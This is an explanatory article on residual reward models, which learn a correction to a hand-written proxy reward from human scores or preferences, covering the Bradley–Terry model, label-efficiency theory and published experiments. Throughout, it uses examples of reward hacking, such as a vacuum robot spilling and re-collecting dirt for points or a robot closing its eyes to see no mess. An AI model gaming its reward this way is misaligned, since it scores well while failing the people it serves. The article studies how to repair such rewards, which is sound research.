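# Residual reward models: learning a correction to a proxy reward

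## What it means to correct a proxy reward

A residual reward model is a reward function that adds a learned correction to a proxy reward, which exists before training starts. In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives the numerical score that a program learns to increase by trial and error. Designers can rarely write one that captures everything they want. A residual reward model lets them keep the function they wrote and use scarce human judgements only to learn where it goes wrong.

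### States, actions, rewards and returns

The program that acts is the agent. At each time step it finds the world in some state s. For a cleaning robot, the state might hold its position, the places where dirt lies and the contents of its bin. The agent takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a, and the agent receives a number, the reward r(s, a, s′). Researchers call this set-up a Markov decision process. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, and a trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions that results when the agent follows it. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards:

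R(τ) = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, without checking whether r is the right score to maximise.

### Why designers settle for a proxy

The true reward is the score that reflects what the designer wants, and it is usually hard to measure. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, give the example of an agent that vacuums a floor. The owner wants a clean floor, but measuring how clean it is takes more work than weighing the dirt in the bag, so the designer uses the weight instead. The weight is a proxy reward, an imperfect substitute that a computer can easily evaluate at every step of training.

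Limited sensors are part of the difficulty. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes an office-cleaning robot that sees only part of the office, so its designers might score it by how few messes it sees. The robot can then score well by closing its eyes. People could supply the missing judgement, but their time costs money, and reinforcement learning needs a reward for every step of a very long training run. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) write that learning a reward from scratch requires so much human feedback that it is too expensive for training real robots.

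A proxy invites reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores well on the proxy and badly on the true reward. For example, if the proxy for good traffic flow is average speed, cars may learn to block highway on-ramps. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses this example and defines a proxy as misspecified if the best policy under the proxy earns a lower expected true return than the best policy under the true reward. By that definition, a proxy can be wrong in many states without being misspecified, as long as the errors don't change which policy is best. The usual remedy for a misspecified proxy is to train an agent, watch what it does, edit the reward by hand and train again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conjecture that this works eventually, but slowly, and only for people with expertise in reinforcement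 learning.

### The decomposition

A residual reward model automates the editing. Write r for the true reward, r₀ for the proxy and g for the correction:

r(s, a, s′) = r₀(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

The proxy r₀ stays fixed, and a learning algorithm estimates g from labels. Some papers call r₀ the prior reward and g the residual. The equation holds for any task, since g = r − r₀ exists for any two rewards, but using it saves labels only if g is easier to learn than r.

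A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* describes a vacuum-cleaning agent that cleans up the dirt, dumps it all back on the floor and cleans it up again. Suppose the floor holds 9 units of dirt, and the proxy gives 1 point for each unit collected and subtracts 0.1 for each action to cover electricity. Collecting one unit takes one action, as does emptying the whole bin onto the floor, and there is no discounting. An agent that cleans once and stops has a proxy return of 9 − 0.9 = 8.1. An agent that cleans, dumps and cleans again collects 18 units in 19 actions, for a proxy return of 18 − 1.9 = 16.1.

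A correction g can remove the credit for dirt the robot spilled itself, with g = −1 for each such unit it picks up and 0 otherwise. The second robot's return then falls by 9 points to 7.1, below the honest robot's 8.1. A second correction removes the same credit by subtracting 1 point per unit when the robot dumps the dirt. Course slides from the University of Washington (2022) mention a penalty of this kind as a possible fix for the vacuum cleaner's score. The last two columns of the table give the return under each correction.

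| Behaviour | Proxy return | Credit removed on re-collection | Credit removed on dumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean once | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Clean, dump, clean again | 16.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Clean, dump, leave the dirt | 8.0 | 8.0 | −1.0 |

The corrections agree exactly on the first two behaviours, so labels on those behaviours cannot distinguish between them. They differ by 9 points on the third, and the first correction gives a robot that leaves the floor filthy almost as high a score as one that leaves it clean. The first correction also depends on who made which dirt. If the robot's state doesn't record this, no learning algorithm can find the correction, however many labels it has.

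### Scores, preferences and the Bradley–Terry model

Labels of the true reward come either as numbers or as comparisons. Numbers are simple to use. If an inspector gives the second episode 7.1 and the proxy gives it 16.1, the correction over that episode should total −9, and fitting g is an ordinary regression on the differences between the labels and the proxy rewards.

A preference label is a judgement that one piece of behaviour is better than another. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Christiano and colleagues, a person watched two short clips of an agent and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. The researchers left the incomparable pairs out of the data. Comparisons are popular because people often find ranking two behaviours easier than demonstrating an ideal one.

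To learn a reward from comparisons one needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B as

P(A ≻ B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

The predicted probability that a person prefers one behaviour over another depends only on the difference between the two returns. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Equal returns give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. The model therefore assumes that the person's choices are noisy, so when two returns differ by 1, it predicts that the person will choose the worse behaviour in about 27 of 100 comparisons.

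For a residual reward model, R is the return under the corrected reward, r₀ + g. The learning algorithm adjusts g to minimise the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

L = −Σ [ y ln P(A ≻ B) + (1 − y) ln P(B ≻ A) ]

Here y is 1 if the person preferred A and 0 if the person preferred B. Suppose A is the robot that cleans once, B is the robot that dumps and cleans again, and the owner prefers A. Under the proxy alone, the difference in returns is 8.1 − 16.1 = −8, so the model gives the owner's choice a probability of about 0.0003, and the loss is 8.0. Under the corrected reward, the difference is +1, the probability is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31.

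The slope of the loss with respect to the difference in returns is −(1 − P), where P is the probability that the model assigns to the person's choice. A pair that the proxy already ranks correctly by a wide margin has P close to 1, so it barely changes g. The spilling pair has P near 0, so its slope is close to −1, the largest possible magnitude, and it changes g much more. A reward model trained from scratch starts with P = 0.5 on every pair, so it has to learn the easy comparisons as well as the hard ones.

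Papers still use the model with little change. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) presents Bradley–Terry and cross-entropy as the standard framework. The inputs differ between papers. Cao and colleagues sum undiscounted rewards over short segments, while Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare discounted returns over whole trajectories.

### Fine-tuning, residual policies and weighted sums

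Fine-tuning also starts with a proxy and some labels, but it changes the proxy's own parameters. If the proxy is a neural network, the designer continues to train it on preferences. Afterwards the original score no longer exists as a separate part, and a change made to fit the labels in one situation may have shifted the score in others. With a correction, the designer can inspect g by itself, or set it to zero to recover the proxy. A correction also works on a proxy that has no trainable parameters, such as a rule written in code. Cao and colleagues also found fine-tuning unstable, because switching from one training objective to another can degrade the reward.

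Residual policy learning shares the word "residual" and corrects something else. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, start from an existing controller π(s), which outputs an action for each state, and learn a term f(s) to add to that action:

π_new(s) = π(s) + f(s)

One of their tasks asks a simulated robot to drag an out-of-reach object to a target with a hook. Their hand-designed controller does this perfectly with a plain block on a flat table, but often fails when the object has a complicated shape and the table has bumps. The reward is 1 when the object reaches the target and 0 otherwise. This reward already describes the intended goal, so reinforcement learning can use it to correct the controller. If the same method were applied to the vacuum cleaner with the dirt-counting proxy, the vacuum cleaner would learn to spill and re-collect dirt more efficiently.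 The technique is still used for robots. *Residual MPC* (2025) adds a learned term to a planning-based controller for locomotion, and *REFINEPPO* (2026) has a single policy repeatedly correct its own proposed action within one decision.

A weighted sum of rewards can also be written as r₀ + g. Silver and colleagues use one in a task where a robot arm pushes a cylinder to a goal: penalties for the cylinder's distance from the goal, the gripper's distance from the cylinder and the size of the action, with weights of 1.25, 0.1 and 0.5. The designer picks such weights and they apply in every state, whereas a correction can be zero in most states and large in a few. In the vacuum example, let w be the weight on collected dirt. Cleaning is worth the electricity only if w is above 0.1, and a round of dumping and re-collecting 9 units loses points only if w is below 0.111. A designer could choose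 a weight in that range, but the range narrows as the bin gets bigger. Cao and colleagues also contrast residual reward models with methods that treat a baseline reward and human preferences as competing objectives and tune weights to find a compromise. In a residual reward model, the proxy is a first guess at the same quantity that the labels measure, so the two don't have to be traded off.

### History

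Programs learned from human reward well before researchers framed the problem as correcting a proxy. Isbell and colleagues built Cobot, a software agent that adapted its behaviour using rewards from people in the text-based online world LambdaMOO. Thomaz and Breazeal let a person train an agent in a virtual kitchen, where it maximised the sum of the human's reward and the environment's. Knox and Stone (2008) introduced *TAMER*, a general framework for training an agent with a person's numerical signals, and between 2010 and 2012 they combined it with ordinary reinforcement learning. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons instead of scores.

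Residual learning was used in other areas before it was applied to rewards. Residual neural networks add a layer's input directly to its output, which speeds up training when the desired output is close to the input. Meanwhile, roboticists learned corrections to analytical physics models, and Silver and colleagues name that work as their inspiration for learning corrections to policies. Johannink and colleagues proposed residual reinforcement learning at the same time and tested it on real robots. In 2025, Cao and colleagues and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues concurrently extended the idea from policies to rewards by using preferences to learn additive corrections to a proxy reward. Cao and colleagues applied their method to robot manipulation and locomotion.

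### The different aim of TAMER with reinforcement learning

Of all these forerunners, the combination of TAMER with reinforcement learning comes closest in its algebra. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, first had people train agents with positive and negative signals and fitted a model Ĥ(s, a) to those signals. They then tried eight ways of using Ĥ to help a standard learning algorithm. One of them replaces the task reward R with

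R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + w · Ĥ(s, a)

Their test task was Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one of them. It loses a point for every time step before it gets there. Learning from the sum earned more total and final reward than the learning algorithm alone. Using Ĥ only to influence the choice of action, without changing the reward, did better overall. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, added a second task, balancing a pole on a cart. On that task the sum made no significant difference even at its best setting, and they recommended influencing actions rather than changing the reward.

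That advice does not carry over to proxy rewards, because Knox and Stone made the opposite assumption about which term to trust. They took the task reward to be flawless by definition but sparse, and the human signal to be rich but flawed. They used the human model to speed up learning and wanted its influence to fade so that the best policies would stay the same. They cite a theorem of Ng and colleagues that, under a few assumptions, a permanent added term is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged only if it has the form φ(s′) − φ(s), the change in some function φ of the state. A correction to a misspecified proxy has to change the best policy, so a term of that form would be useless.

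The correction also has to last. Knox and Stone multiplied w by 0.98 after every episode. If the vacuum cleaner's correction started at full strength and shrank at that rate, then after six episodes the vacuum cleaner would gain net reward by spilling dirt and collecting it again.

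## When a correction needs fewer labels than a full reward

Any reward can be written as any proxy plus some correction, so splitting the reward in two saves no labels by itself. Linear regression shows this. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the dirt collected and the electricity used, and the proxy is a sum of the same features with weights β₀. Let X be the table of feature values for the labelled examples and y the list of labels. Fitting the reward directly by least squares gives the weights (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. Fitting a correction to the differences y − Xβ₀ gives (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy − β₀. Adding β₀ back gives the first answer again, so the corrected reward is the same however good or bad the proxy is.

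Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write only that decomposing the reward into a proxy and a correction may improve data efficiency when the correction lies in a lower-dimensional space than the full reward. Learning the correction takes fewer labels only if the learning algorithm favours some corrections over others and the true correction is among those it favours.

### Favouring small corrections

Cao and colleagues derive a preference for small corrections from Bayes' rule. If D is the set of preference labels, the probability of a reward function given the labels is

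p(r | D) ∝ p(D | r) · p(r)

They assume that, before any labels arrive, the true reward follows a normal distribution centred on the proxy, with variance σ². Its logarithm is

log p(r) = −(r − r₀)² / (2σ²) + constant = −g² / (2σ²) + constant

The logarithm of p(D | r) is the negative of the cross-entropy loss L. Finding the most probable reward therefore means choosing g to minimise

L + g² / (2σ²)

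(The second line of the derivation in the paper's appendix has a plus sign before the squared term, but the later lines correctly have a minus sign.) The variance σ² represents how wrong the designer expects the proxy to be. If σ² is small, the penalty is large, and g stays near zero unless many labels contradict the proxy.

Centring the same normal distribution on zero gives a penalty on r², a standard way to regularise a reward learned from scratch. Learning from scratch with this penalty is therefore the same as learning a correction to a proxy that is zero everywhere. Whether the proxy saves labels depends on whether r₀ is a better first guess than zero.

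The derivation motivates the method more than it describes the experiments. In the experiments, Cao and colleagues drop the squared penalty and use a tanh function to keep the correction between −1 and 1. This rules out large corrections, but it doesn't favour a correction of 0.1 over one of 0.9. A neural network that starts with outputs near zero and trains for a limited time will still tend towards small corrections, but nobody has chosen how strong that tendency is.

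### What a close proxy is worth

A reward with a single unknown weight shows how much a good first guess can save. Suppose each label equals the true weight plus noise of variance 1, and the designer's uncertainty about the weight before any labels has variance v. After n labels, the variance of the error is 1 / (1/v + n). To bring it down to a target e, the designer needs

n = 1/e − 1/v

Let v be 1 for learning from scratch and 0.1 for learning a correction, so that the proxy is already fairly close.

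| Target error variance | Labels from scratch | Labels for a correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 90 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 990 |

The proxy saves 9 labels in every row. At a loose target, that is all the labels a full reward would need. At 0.05 it is nearly half of them, and at 0.001 it is a very small share. A proxy that is only close to the true reward saves a fixed number of labels, so it helps most when the designer can collect few labels or can tolerate a rough reward.

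The fixed number of labels that the proxy is worth grows with the noise in the labels. If the noise variance is 4, the proxy is worth 36 labels. Preference labels act like noisy scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison between two behaviours whose features differ by 1 carries information P(1 − P) about the weight, where P is the predicted probability of the person's choice. This is at most 1/4, when P = 1/2, so 9 numerical labels with noise variance 1 correspond to at least 36 comparisons.

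This analysis holds only if the designer has judged the proxy's quality correctly. Suppose the designer sets v = 0.1, but the correction really has a variance of 1, so the proxy is no better a guess than zero. The average squared error after n labels is then (100 + n) / (10 + n)². It takes 44 labels to bring this down to 0.05, which is 25 more than the 19 needed from scratch. If the proxy had been as good as the designer assumed, using it would have saved 9 labels compared with starting from scratch.

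### Corrections that involve few features

A correction saves labels in a different way when the proxy is exactly right about most features and wrong about a few. *Predicting with Proxies* (Bastani, 2018) studies this case for ordinary prediction problems. One example is a travel site that has plenty of data on which hotels people click and little on which they book. On data from Expedia, the models fitted to clicks and bookings had nearly the same coefficients, with the notable exception of price. People look at expensive hotels that they don't book.

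Bastani writes the true weights as the proxy's weights plus a vector δ, in which only s of the d entries differ from zero. The method has two steps. The first fits the proxy's weights β_proxy to the plentiful proxy data by least squares. The second fits the true weights β to the scarce true labels by minimising

(1/n) · ‖y − Xβ‖² + λ · ‖β − β_proxy‖₁

The last term is the sum of the absolute differences between the new weights and the proxy's weights. Unlike a squared penalty, it sets many of these differences to exactly zero, so the labels go towards finding the few weights that are wrong.

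Let σ² be the noise variance of the true labels and ξ the error that the designer will accept, summed over all the weights in absolute value. Leaving out constants, the number of true labels needed is

from scratch: d² σ² / ξ²
with a sparse correction: s² σ² log²(dσ/ξ) / ξ²

For example, take 100 features, a noise variance of 1 and a target of ξ = 0.5. The expressions for the full reward and the correction are then in the ratio 100² to 28s², where s is the number of wrong weights. If 3 weights are wrong, the correction needs about a fortieth of the labels. If 20 are wrong, it needs slightly more than learning from scratch. Both expressions contain the same factor 1/ξ², so a stricter target leaves the ratio almost unchanged. A sparse correction therefore divides the number of labels needed by a nearly constant factor, whereas a close proxy only subtracts from that number.

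The result assumes that outcomes are linear in the features, with noise that rarely takes extreme values, and that the absolute true weights have a bounded sum. The proxy data must be rich enough to determine every proxy weight and contain on the order of s²d² examples, ignoring factors for noise and logarithms. In the true data, the features whose proxy weights are wrong must vary in ways that the other features can't reproduce, which Bastani states formally as a compatibility condition. A hand-written proxy avoids the requirements on proxy data because its weights are in the code. Bastani also extends the guarantee to generalised linear models, which include logistic regression. This is relevant to rewards because the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward is a logistic regression on the differences between two trajectories' features.

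Without such structure, Bastani warns, estimating the proxy's error can be harder than estimating the true model directly. Two common methods also fail to exploit this structure. One averages the proxy with a model learned from scratch, and the other trains a single model on both datasets with extra weight on the true labels. Bastani proves that neither method can beat the better of the proxy and the model learned from scratch by more than a constant factor. Squared penalties don't exploit the structure either, because they shrink all the differences without singling any out. The Gaussian prior of Cao and colleagues leads to a squared penalty, so it would not give the larger reduction in labels even if the true correction were sparse.

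Sparsity also depends on which features the designer chooses. The vacuum cleaner's correction involves one feature if "dirt the robot spilled itself" is among them. If the features describe only positions and quantities of dirt, the same correction has to combine many of them and may no longer be sparse.

### Corrections that are smoother than the reward

A neural network reward has no short list of weights to compare, but the correction can still be simpler than the full reward if it varies more gently from state to state. Du, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *Hypothesis Transfer Learning via Transformation Functions*, give a one-dimensional example in which the proxy is sin(4πx) and the true function is sin(4πx) + 4πx. A learner that starts from the proxy only has to fit the straight line 4πx, instead of every wave of the true function.

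They measure smoothness by an exponent α between 0 and 1: the function may change by at most a constant times the distance between two inputs raised to the power α. A larger α means a smoother function. For kernel smoothing, which predicts each value from a weighted average of nearby labels, the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise falls with the number of true labels n as

n^(−2α / (2α + d))

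Here d is the number of input dimensions, and α describes the function being learned, which is the true reward when learning from scratch and the correction otherwise. A second term of the same form covers the error in estimating the proxy from its own data, and is zero for a proxy written in code. The theorem requires that the proxy data cover the inputs where true labels are collected, and that no part of the region covered by either dataset is sampled too thinly.

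In one dimension, with α = 1/4 for the reward and α = 1/2 for the correction, the error falls as n^(−1/3) when learning the reward from scratch and as n^(−1/2) when learning the correction. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 1,000 labels from scratch and 100 for the correction. Reaching 0.01 takes 1,000,000 labels from scratch and 10,000 for the correction. In this example, the saving in labels grows as the designer demands more accuracy.

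The formula is much less encouraging when the state has many dimensions. The simulated robot arm used by Cao and colleagues has a state of 39 numbers. With d = 39, cutting the error by a factor of ten takes 10⁴⁰ times as many labels if α = 1/2, and about 10²⁰ times as many if α is near 1. Yet these robots learned from a few thousand comparisons, so smoothness alone can't explain why so few were enough. The reward or the correction must depend on far fewer than 39 quantities, or the policy must need only a rough estimate of it.

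A correction can also be less smooth than the true reward. Cao and colleagues illustrate their method with a car whose hand-written proxy is −1 within 0.1 of an obstacle, 10 within 0.5 of the goal and 0 elsewhere. If the true reward changed gradually with distance, the correction would have to cancel the proxy's jumps and supply the gradual change. Rules with thresholds are easy to write and are a common source of this problem.

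Du and colleagues tested their approach on two robotics datasets with 8 inputs each. They trained a proxy on 320 examples from a nearly linear, low-noise task and corrected it with labels from a non-linear, noisy one. The table gives the mean squared errors for kernel ridge regression, a standard non-linear method.

| True labels | From scratch | Proxy plus correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.080 | 0.146 |
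| 20 | 0.078 | 0.066 |
| 40 | 0.063 | 0.053 |
| 80 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| 160 | 0.048 | 0.043 |
| 320 | 0.040 | 0.041 |

With 80 labels, the corrected proxy was as accurate as a model trained from scratch on 160. By 320 labels, the advantage had disappeared. With 10 labels, the correction did much worse and its results varied widely between runs, perhaps because the method's tuning parameters also had to be chosen using those 10 labels.

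In the second test, a proxy that was useless on its own still made the results more reliable. The task was to predict a person's reaction time from brain scans, using a proxy trained on other people. The proxy alone did worse than always guessing the average, with an R² of −0.88. Correcting it with 80 labels from the person in question gave a mean R² of 0.108, against 0.104 from scratch. The means are practically equal, but the standard deviation was 0.07 with the proxy and 0.24 without it.

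### How closely the proxy must follow the true reward

Sparsity and smoothness affect how quickly the error falls as labels come in. The starting point depends on how much variation is left once the proxy has been subtracted. Over the states in the labelled data,

Var(r − r₀) = Var(r) + Var(r₀) − 2 Cov(r, r₀)

The correction r − r₀ has a smaller variance than the true reward r only if Var(r₀) < 2 Cov(r, r₀), where r₀ is the proxy. Equivalently, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward must exceed half the ratio of the proxy's standard deviation to the true reward's. This threshold is 0.5 when their variances are equal. If the proxy's standard deviation is more than twice the true reward's, the correction has the larger variance even when proxy and reward are perfectly correlated, because subtracting the proxy leaves a larger variation with the opposite sign.

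Fitting a scale b to the proxy removes this problem. The variance of r − b·r₀ is smallest when b = Cov(r, r₀) / Var(r₀). The variance is then Var(r) · (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between r and r₀. The table gives the share of the true reward's variance that remains when the proxy has the same variance as the true reward.

| Correlation | Proxy subtracted as it is | Proxy with a fitted scale |
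|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 19% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 75% |
| 0 | 200% | 100% |
| −0.9 | 380% | 19% |

With a fitted scale, any nonzero correlation reduces the variance, and a proxy with the wrong sign is as useful as one with the right sign. Fitting the scale means learning one more number from the labels, which is usually worthwhile, particularly with preferences. The Bradley–Terry model turns return differences into probabilities, so the units of the reward matter, and a designer who wrote the proxy in dollars or metres had no reason to choose units that fit the model.

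Variance is not the same thing as difficulty, however. Suppose the true reward is a straight line and the proxy is the same line with a faint, rapid ripple added. The correlation may be 0.99, and with two or three noisy labels the proxy is hard to beat. But the correction is the ripple, which takes many labels to trace, while the line has only two coefficients. Given enough labels, learning from scratch overtakes the correction. A high correlation establishes that the proxy is a good start, and says little about the cost of perfecting it. (The same variance condition applies to estimating a policy's average true return from a few labels, where only the average matters and the ripple does no harm.)

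### What the theory of reward repair proves

The results so far concern prediction from labels already collected. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues analyse a case where the algorithm also chooses what to compare. Their method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), compares the behaviour of a policy trained on the corrected reward with that of a reference policy, then updates the correction.

PBRR needs one preference in a constructed task where the agent takes a single action out of n. The proxy ranks action 1 first and action n second, while the true reward ranks action n first and action 2 second. The reference policy always takes action 2. PBRR asks a person to compare action 1, which has the highest proxy reward, with action 2. The person prefers action 2, so PBRR lowers the reward of action 1 below that of action 2. Action n, the best action, now has the highest corrected reward.

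The baseline in the proof picks both actions in each comparison at random. Only a comparison that includes action 1 can lower action 1's reward, and each comparison includes it with probability 2/n, so the baseline needs n/2 comparisons on average to get one that does. It needs more if action 1 is truly better than some of the other actions, because comparisons with those don't lower its reward. With 100 actions, the correction needs 1 preference, while the baseline needs at least 50 on average.

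This gap measures the value of choosing the comparison well, because the random baseline starts from the same proxy and applies the same update. The proxy also helps in this example, but only because it already ranks the best action second. Finding the best of 100 actions from scratch would take at least 99 noiseless comparisons, since each of the other actions has to lose once. In a second example by the same researchers, the best action isn't next in the proxy's ranking. PBRR settles on an action that beats the reference policy's. The person's preference then agrees with the proxy's ranking, so the algorithm doesn't try other actions and never finds the best one.

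Their general theorem is about regret, the total true return lost by running imperfect policies while learning. It assumes that a trajectory's true return is linear in d known features, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the algorithm knows how the world responds to actions. After T rounds, the regret is at most of order

C₁ · (κ√λ·W + κ√d + BW√d) · √(Td)

up to logarithmic factors. W and B bound the sizes of the weights and features, λ is a regularisation constant, and κ grows as preferences become more predictable. C₁ is at least 1 and sets how readily the algorithm uses the reference policy in place of the most informative comparison. Apart from C₁, this is the bound that Pacchiano and colleagues proved in 2023 for a method that learns from preferences without a proxy.

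The formula has no term for the quality of the proxy, so the guarantee is the same for a nearly perfect proxy as for a useless one. It is also slightly weaker than the guarantee for learning without a proxy. The guarantee shows that PBRR keeps the known rate of learning, but it doesn't prove that a correction needs fewer labels than a full reward. A second theorem, for when the algorithm doesn't know how the world responds, has the same limitation.

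The bound also doesn't cover the version of PBRR used in the main experiments, which sets C₁ = 0 and always compares against the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the covered version on three tiny random tasks with 6 states and 3 actions. Over 50,000 rounds, regret grew more slowly than √T, as the theorem predicts. To get this result, they had to set the width of the confidence region by hand, because a region that is too wide never rules out any policy. The evidence that PBRR saves labels in practice comes from its benchmark experiments.

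### Tests with deliberately bad proxies

If the proxy is the reason a correction needs fewer labels, replacing it with a bad one should make the results worse. Cao and colleagues tested this on simulated robot tasks, comparing their method with PEBBLE, the preference-learning algorithm it builds on, which learns the reward from scratch. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran similar tests of PBRR, mostly in a small grid world where an agent waters tomatoes and a sprinkler can mislead it by making every tomato look watered.

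| Method | Proxy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Zero everywhere | Behind PEBBLE early in training |
| Cao and colleagues | Random values | Still learned the task |
| Cao and colleagues | Negated, pressing a button | 100% success |
| Cao and colleagues | Negated, unlocking a door | Learned more slowly than PEBBLE |
| PBRR | Penalises 3 of 9 tomatoes | Near-optimal, with more preferences than usual |
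| PBRR | Traffic reward without its speed term | Repaired after one round of preferences |
| PBRR | Randomly initialised neural network | Not near-optimal |

The zero proxy is the most useful control because it changes only the proxy. It did worse than PEBBLE at first because Cao and colleagues removed PEBBLE's opening phase, in which the agent explores without any reward. Comparing the full method with PEBBLE therefore mixes the effect of the proxy with the effect of dropping this phase.

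The variance formula helps explain how a correction can succeed with a negated proxy. Negation preserves the proxy's information, so an algorithm that can fit a negative scale loses nothing. Cao and colleagues' correction can do this because it receives the proxy's value as an input, along with the state and action. It only has to learn that lower proxy values go with preferred behaviour, a relationship that holds everywhere. On the button task, the corrected reward ranked nearly all pairs correctly within 50,000 steps, after about 500 preferences, while an agent trained on the negated proxy alone learned nothing. Learning was slower on the door task. Undoing a wrong sign still takes labels, and during the first rounds the agent trains on a reward that favours the wrong behaviour.

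The conflicting results with random proxies probably come from several differences between the experiments:

- **The kind of randomness.** Cao and colleagues describe their random proxy as a random value on the same scale as the correction. If the value is drawn afresh at every step, no behaviour can earn more of it on average, and it amounts to noise. A random neural network is a fixed function of the state. It gives high scores to particular arbitrary places, and a policy can learn to go there.
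- **The inputs to the correction.** Since the correction of Cao and colleagues takes the proxy's value as an input, it can learn to subtract that value without knowing where it came from. PBRR's correction depends only on the states and the action, so it has to learn the shape of the random function from preferences.
- **The penalty.** PBRR penalises corrections on pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly, on the assumption that it is right for a good reason. A random proxy ranks many pairs correctly by luck, and the penalty then protects its errors. PBRR relaxes the penalty as more such pairs accumulate.
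- **The labels.** Cao and colleagues used error-free comparisons of 50-step clips in these tests, with a budget of 5,000 for each of the two tasks. The grid-world preferences covered whole 100-step episodes and included random errors, so each one revealed less about any particular state.

No experiment has separated these explanations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that the robot method works because its proxies lead the agent towards the goal. That fits the ordinary robot results, but it can't explain success with a negated proxy, which leads the agent away from the goal. They recommend learning from scratch when the proxy has no information about the task.

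The traffic result is the most encouraging for designers. The researchers made the proxy by deleting one term from the true reward, so the correction only had to supply that term, and a single round of 361 preferences was enough. The example was artificial, but forgetting one consideration is a realistic mistake.

### Deciding with pilot labels

A designer rarely knows in advance whether the correction is sparse, smooth or merely small. The designer can decide whether to use the proxy by comparing models with and without it on a modest set of pilot labels, then reuse those labels to train whichever model predicts better. For a total budget of 500 or more labels, a pilot of about 100 is reasonable. With a much smaller budget, the designer can compare the models by cross-validation on the whole dataset.

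1. **Sample behaviour that the trained policy might show.** Label episodes from a policy trained on the proxy, from a reference policy and from a few policies in between. A proxy can correlate well with the true reward on ordinary behaviour and badly on the behaviour that it encourages.

2. **Measure the proxy.** With numerical scores, compute the two standard deviations and the correlation. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 2, the proxy has 5, and the correlation is 0.7. Subtracting the proxy as it stands raises the variance from 4 to 4 + 25 − 14 = 15. Multiplying it first by b = 0.7 × 2/5 = 0.28 lowers the variance to about 2. With 100 labels, the standard error of this correlation is about 0.05. With preferences, fit the single number b in P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(R₀(A) − R₀(B)))), where R₀ is the return under the proxy. A value near 1 means the proxy is on the right scale.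 If b is clearly negative, look for a sign error in the code before spending labels on it.

3. **Fit the competing models.** Train a reward from scratch, a correction to the proxy, and a correction to the proxy with a fitted scale. Use the same features or network for all three, tune the penalty separately for each, and train on subsets of 20, 40 and 80 labels. Score every model on labels that it hasn't seen, and repeat with different random splits. Du and colleagues prove that, for regression, the number of validation labels needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidate forms. If learning from scratch is among the candidates, the chosen model's error is at most a constant factor worse than learning from scratch would give.

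4. **Count the saving in labels.** For each error level, find how many labels the model from scratch needs to match the corrected proxy. If the correction gets by with 20 labels where the other needs 40, and with 60 where it needs 80, the proxy is worth about 20 labels, which is negligible in a budget of 500. If the pairs are 20 against 40 and 40 against 80, the correction is halving the cost, and it may go on doing so.

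5. **Keep the proxy only if it wins clearly.** If the difference between the models is no larger than the difference between random splits, train the reward from scratch on all the pilot labels. The proxy can still be useful for producing varied behaviour to label, even when it has no place in the reward.

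## Choosing the form and size of the correction

When labels are few, the form of the correction determines which of the proxy's mistakes are easy to fix, and a limit on the correction's size can make some mistakes impossible to fix.

### What each form can repair

| Form | Corrected reward | Suits | Cannot repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | r₀ + g | Missing terms, undeserved credit in particular states | Errors larger than the limit on g |
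| Scaled and additive | b·r₀ + g | The same, plus wrong units or a wrong sign | Errors that exceed the limit on g after scaling |
| Multiplicative | r₀ · m | Credit that is wrong by a factor | A proxy of 0 where the true reward is not 0 |
| Gated | r₀ · m, with m from 0 to 1 | Credit that should depend on a condition | Positive rewards that are too low |
| Conditioned | r₀ + g(s, a, r₀) | Errors that follow the proxy's value | Errors larger than the limit on g |

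If the proxy gives 0 in a state where the true reward is 5, an additive correction of 5 fixes the error, but no finite multiplier can. Multipliers are therefore a poor choice when the designer has forgotten a whole consideration.

Multiplicative gates work better than additive corrections when an act should earn nothing. Suppose a forbidden act earns 10 under the proxy and the best permitted act earns 5. A learned penalty of 3 leaves the forbidden act with 7, so the agent still prefers it. A gate of 0 reduces its reward to 0, however large the original reward was. But if every permitted act earns −1, the agent will still choose the forbidden act, because 0 is the best score available. Gates can also bring negative rewards closer to zero. For example, a gate of 0.5 improves a bad act's score from −4 to −2. A multiplicative correction therefore needs a proxy whose zero means "worth nothing".

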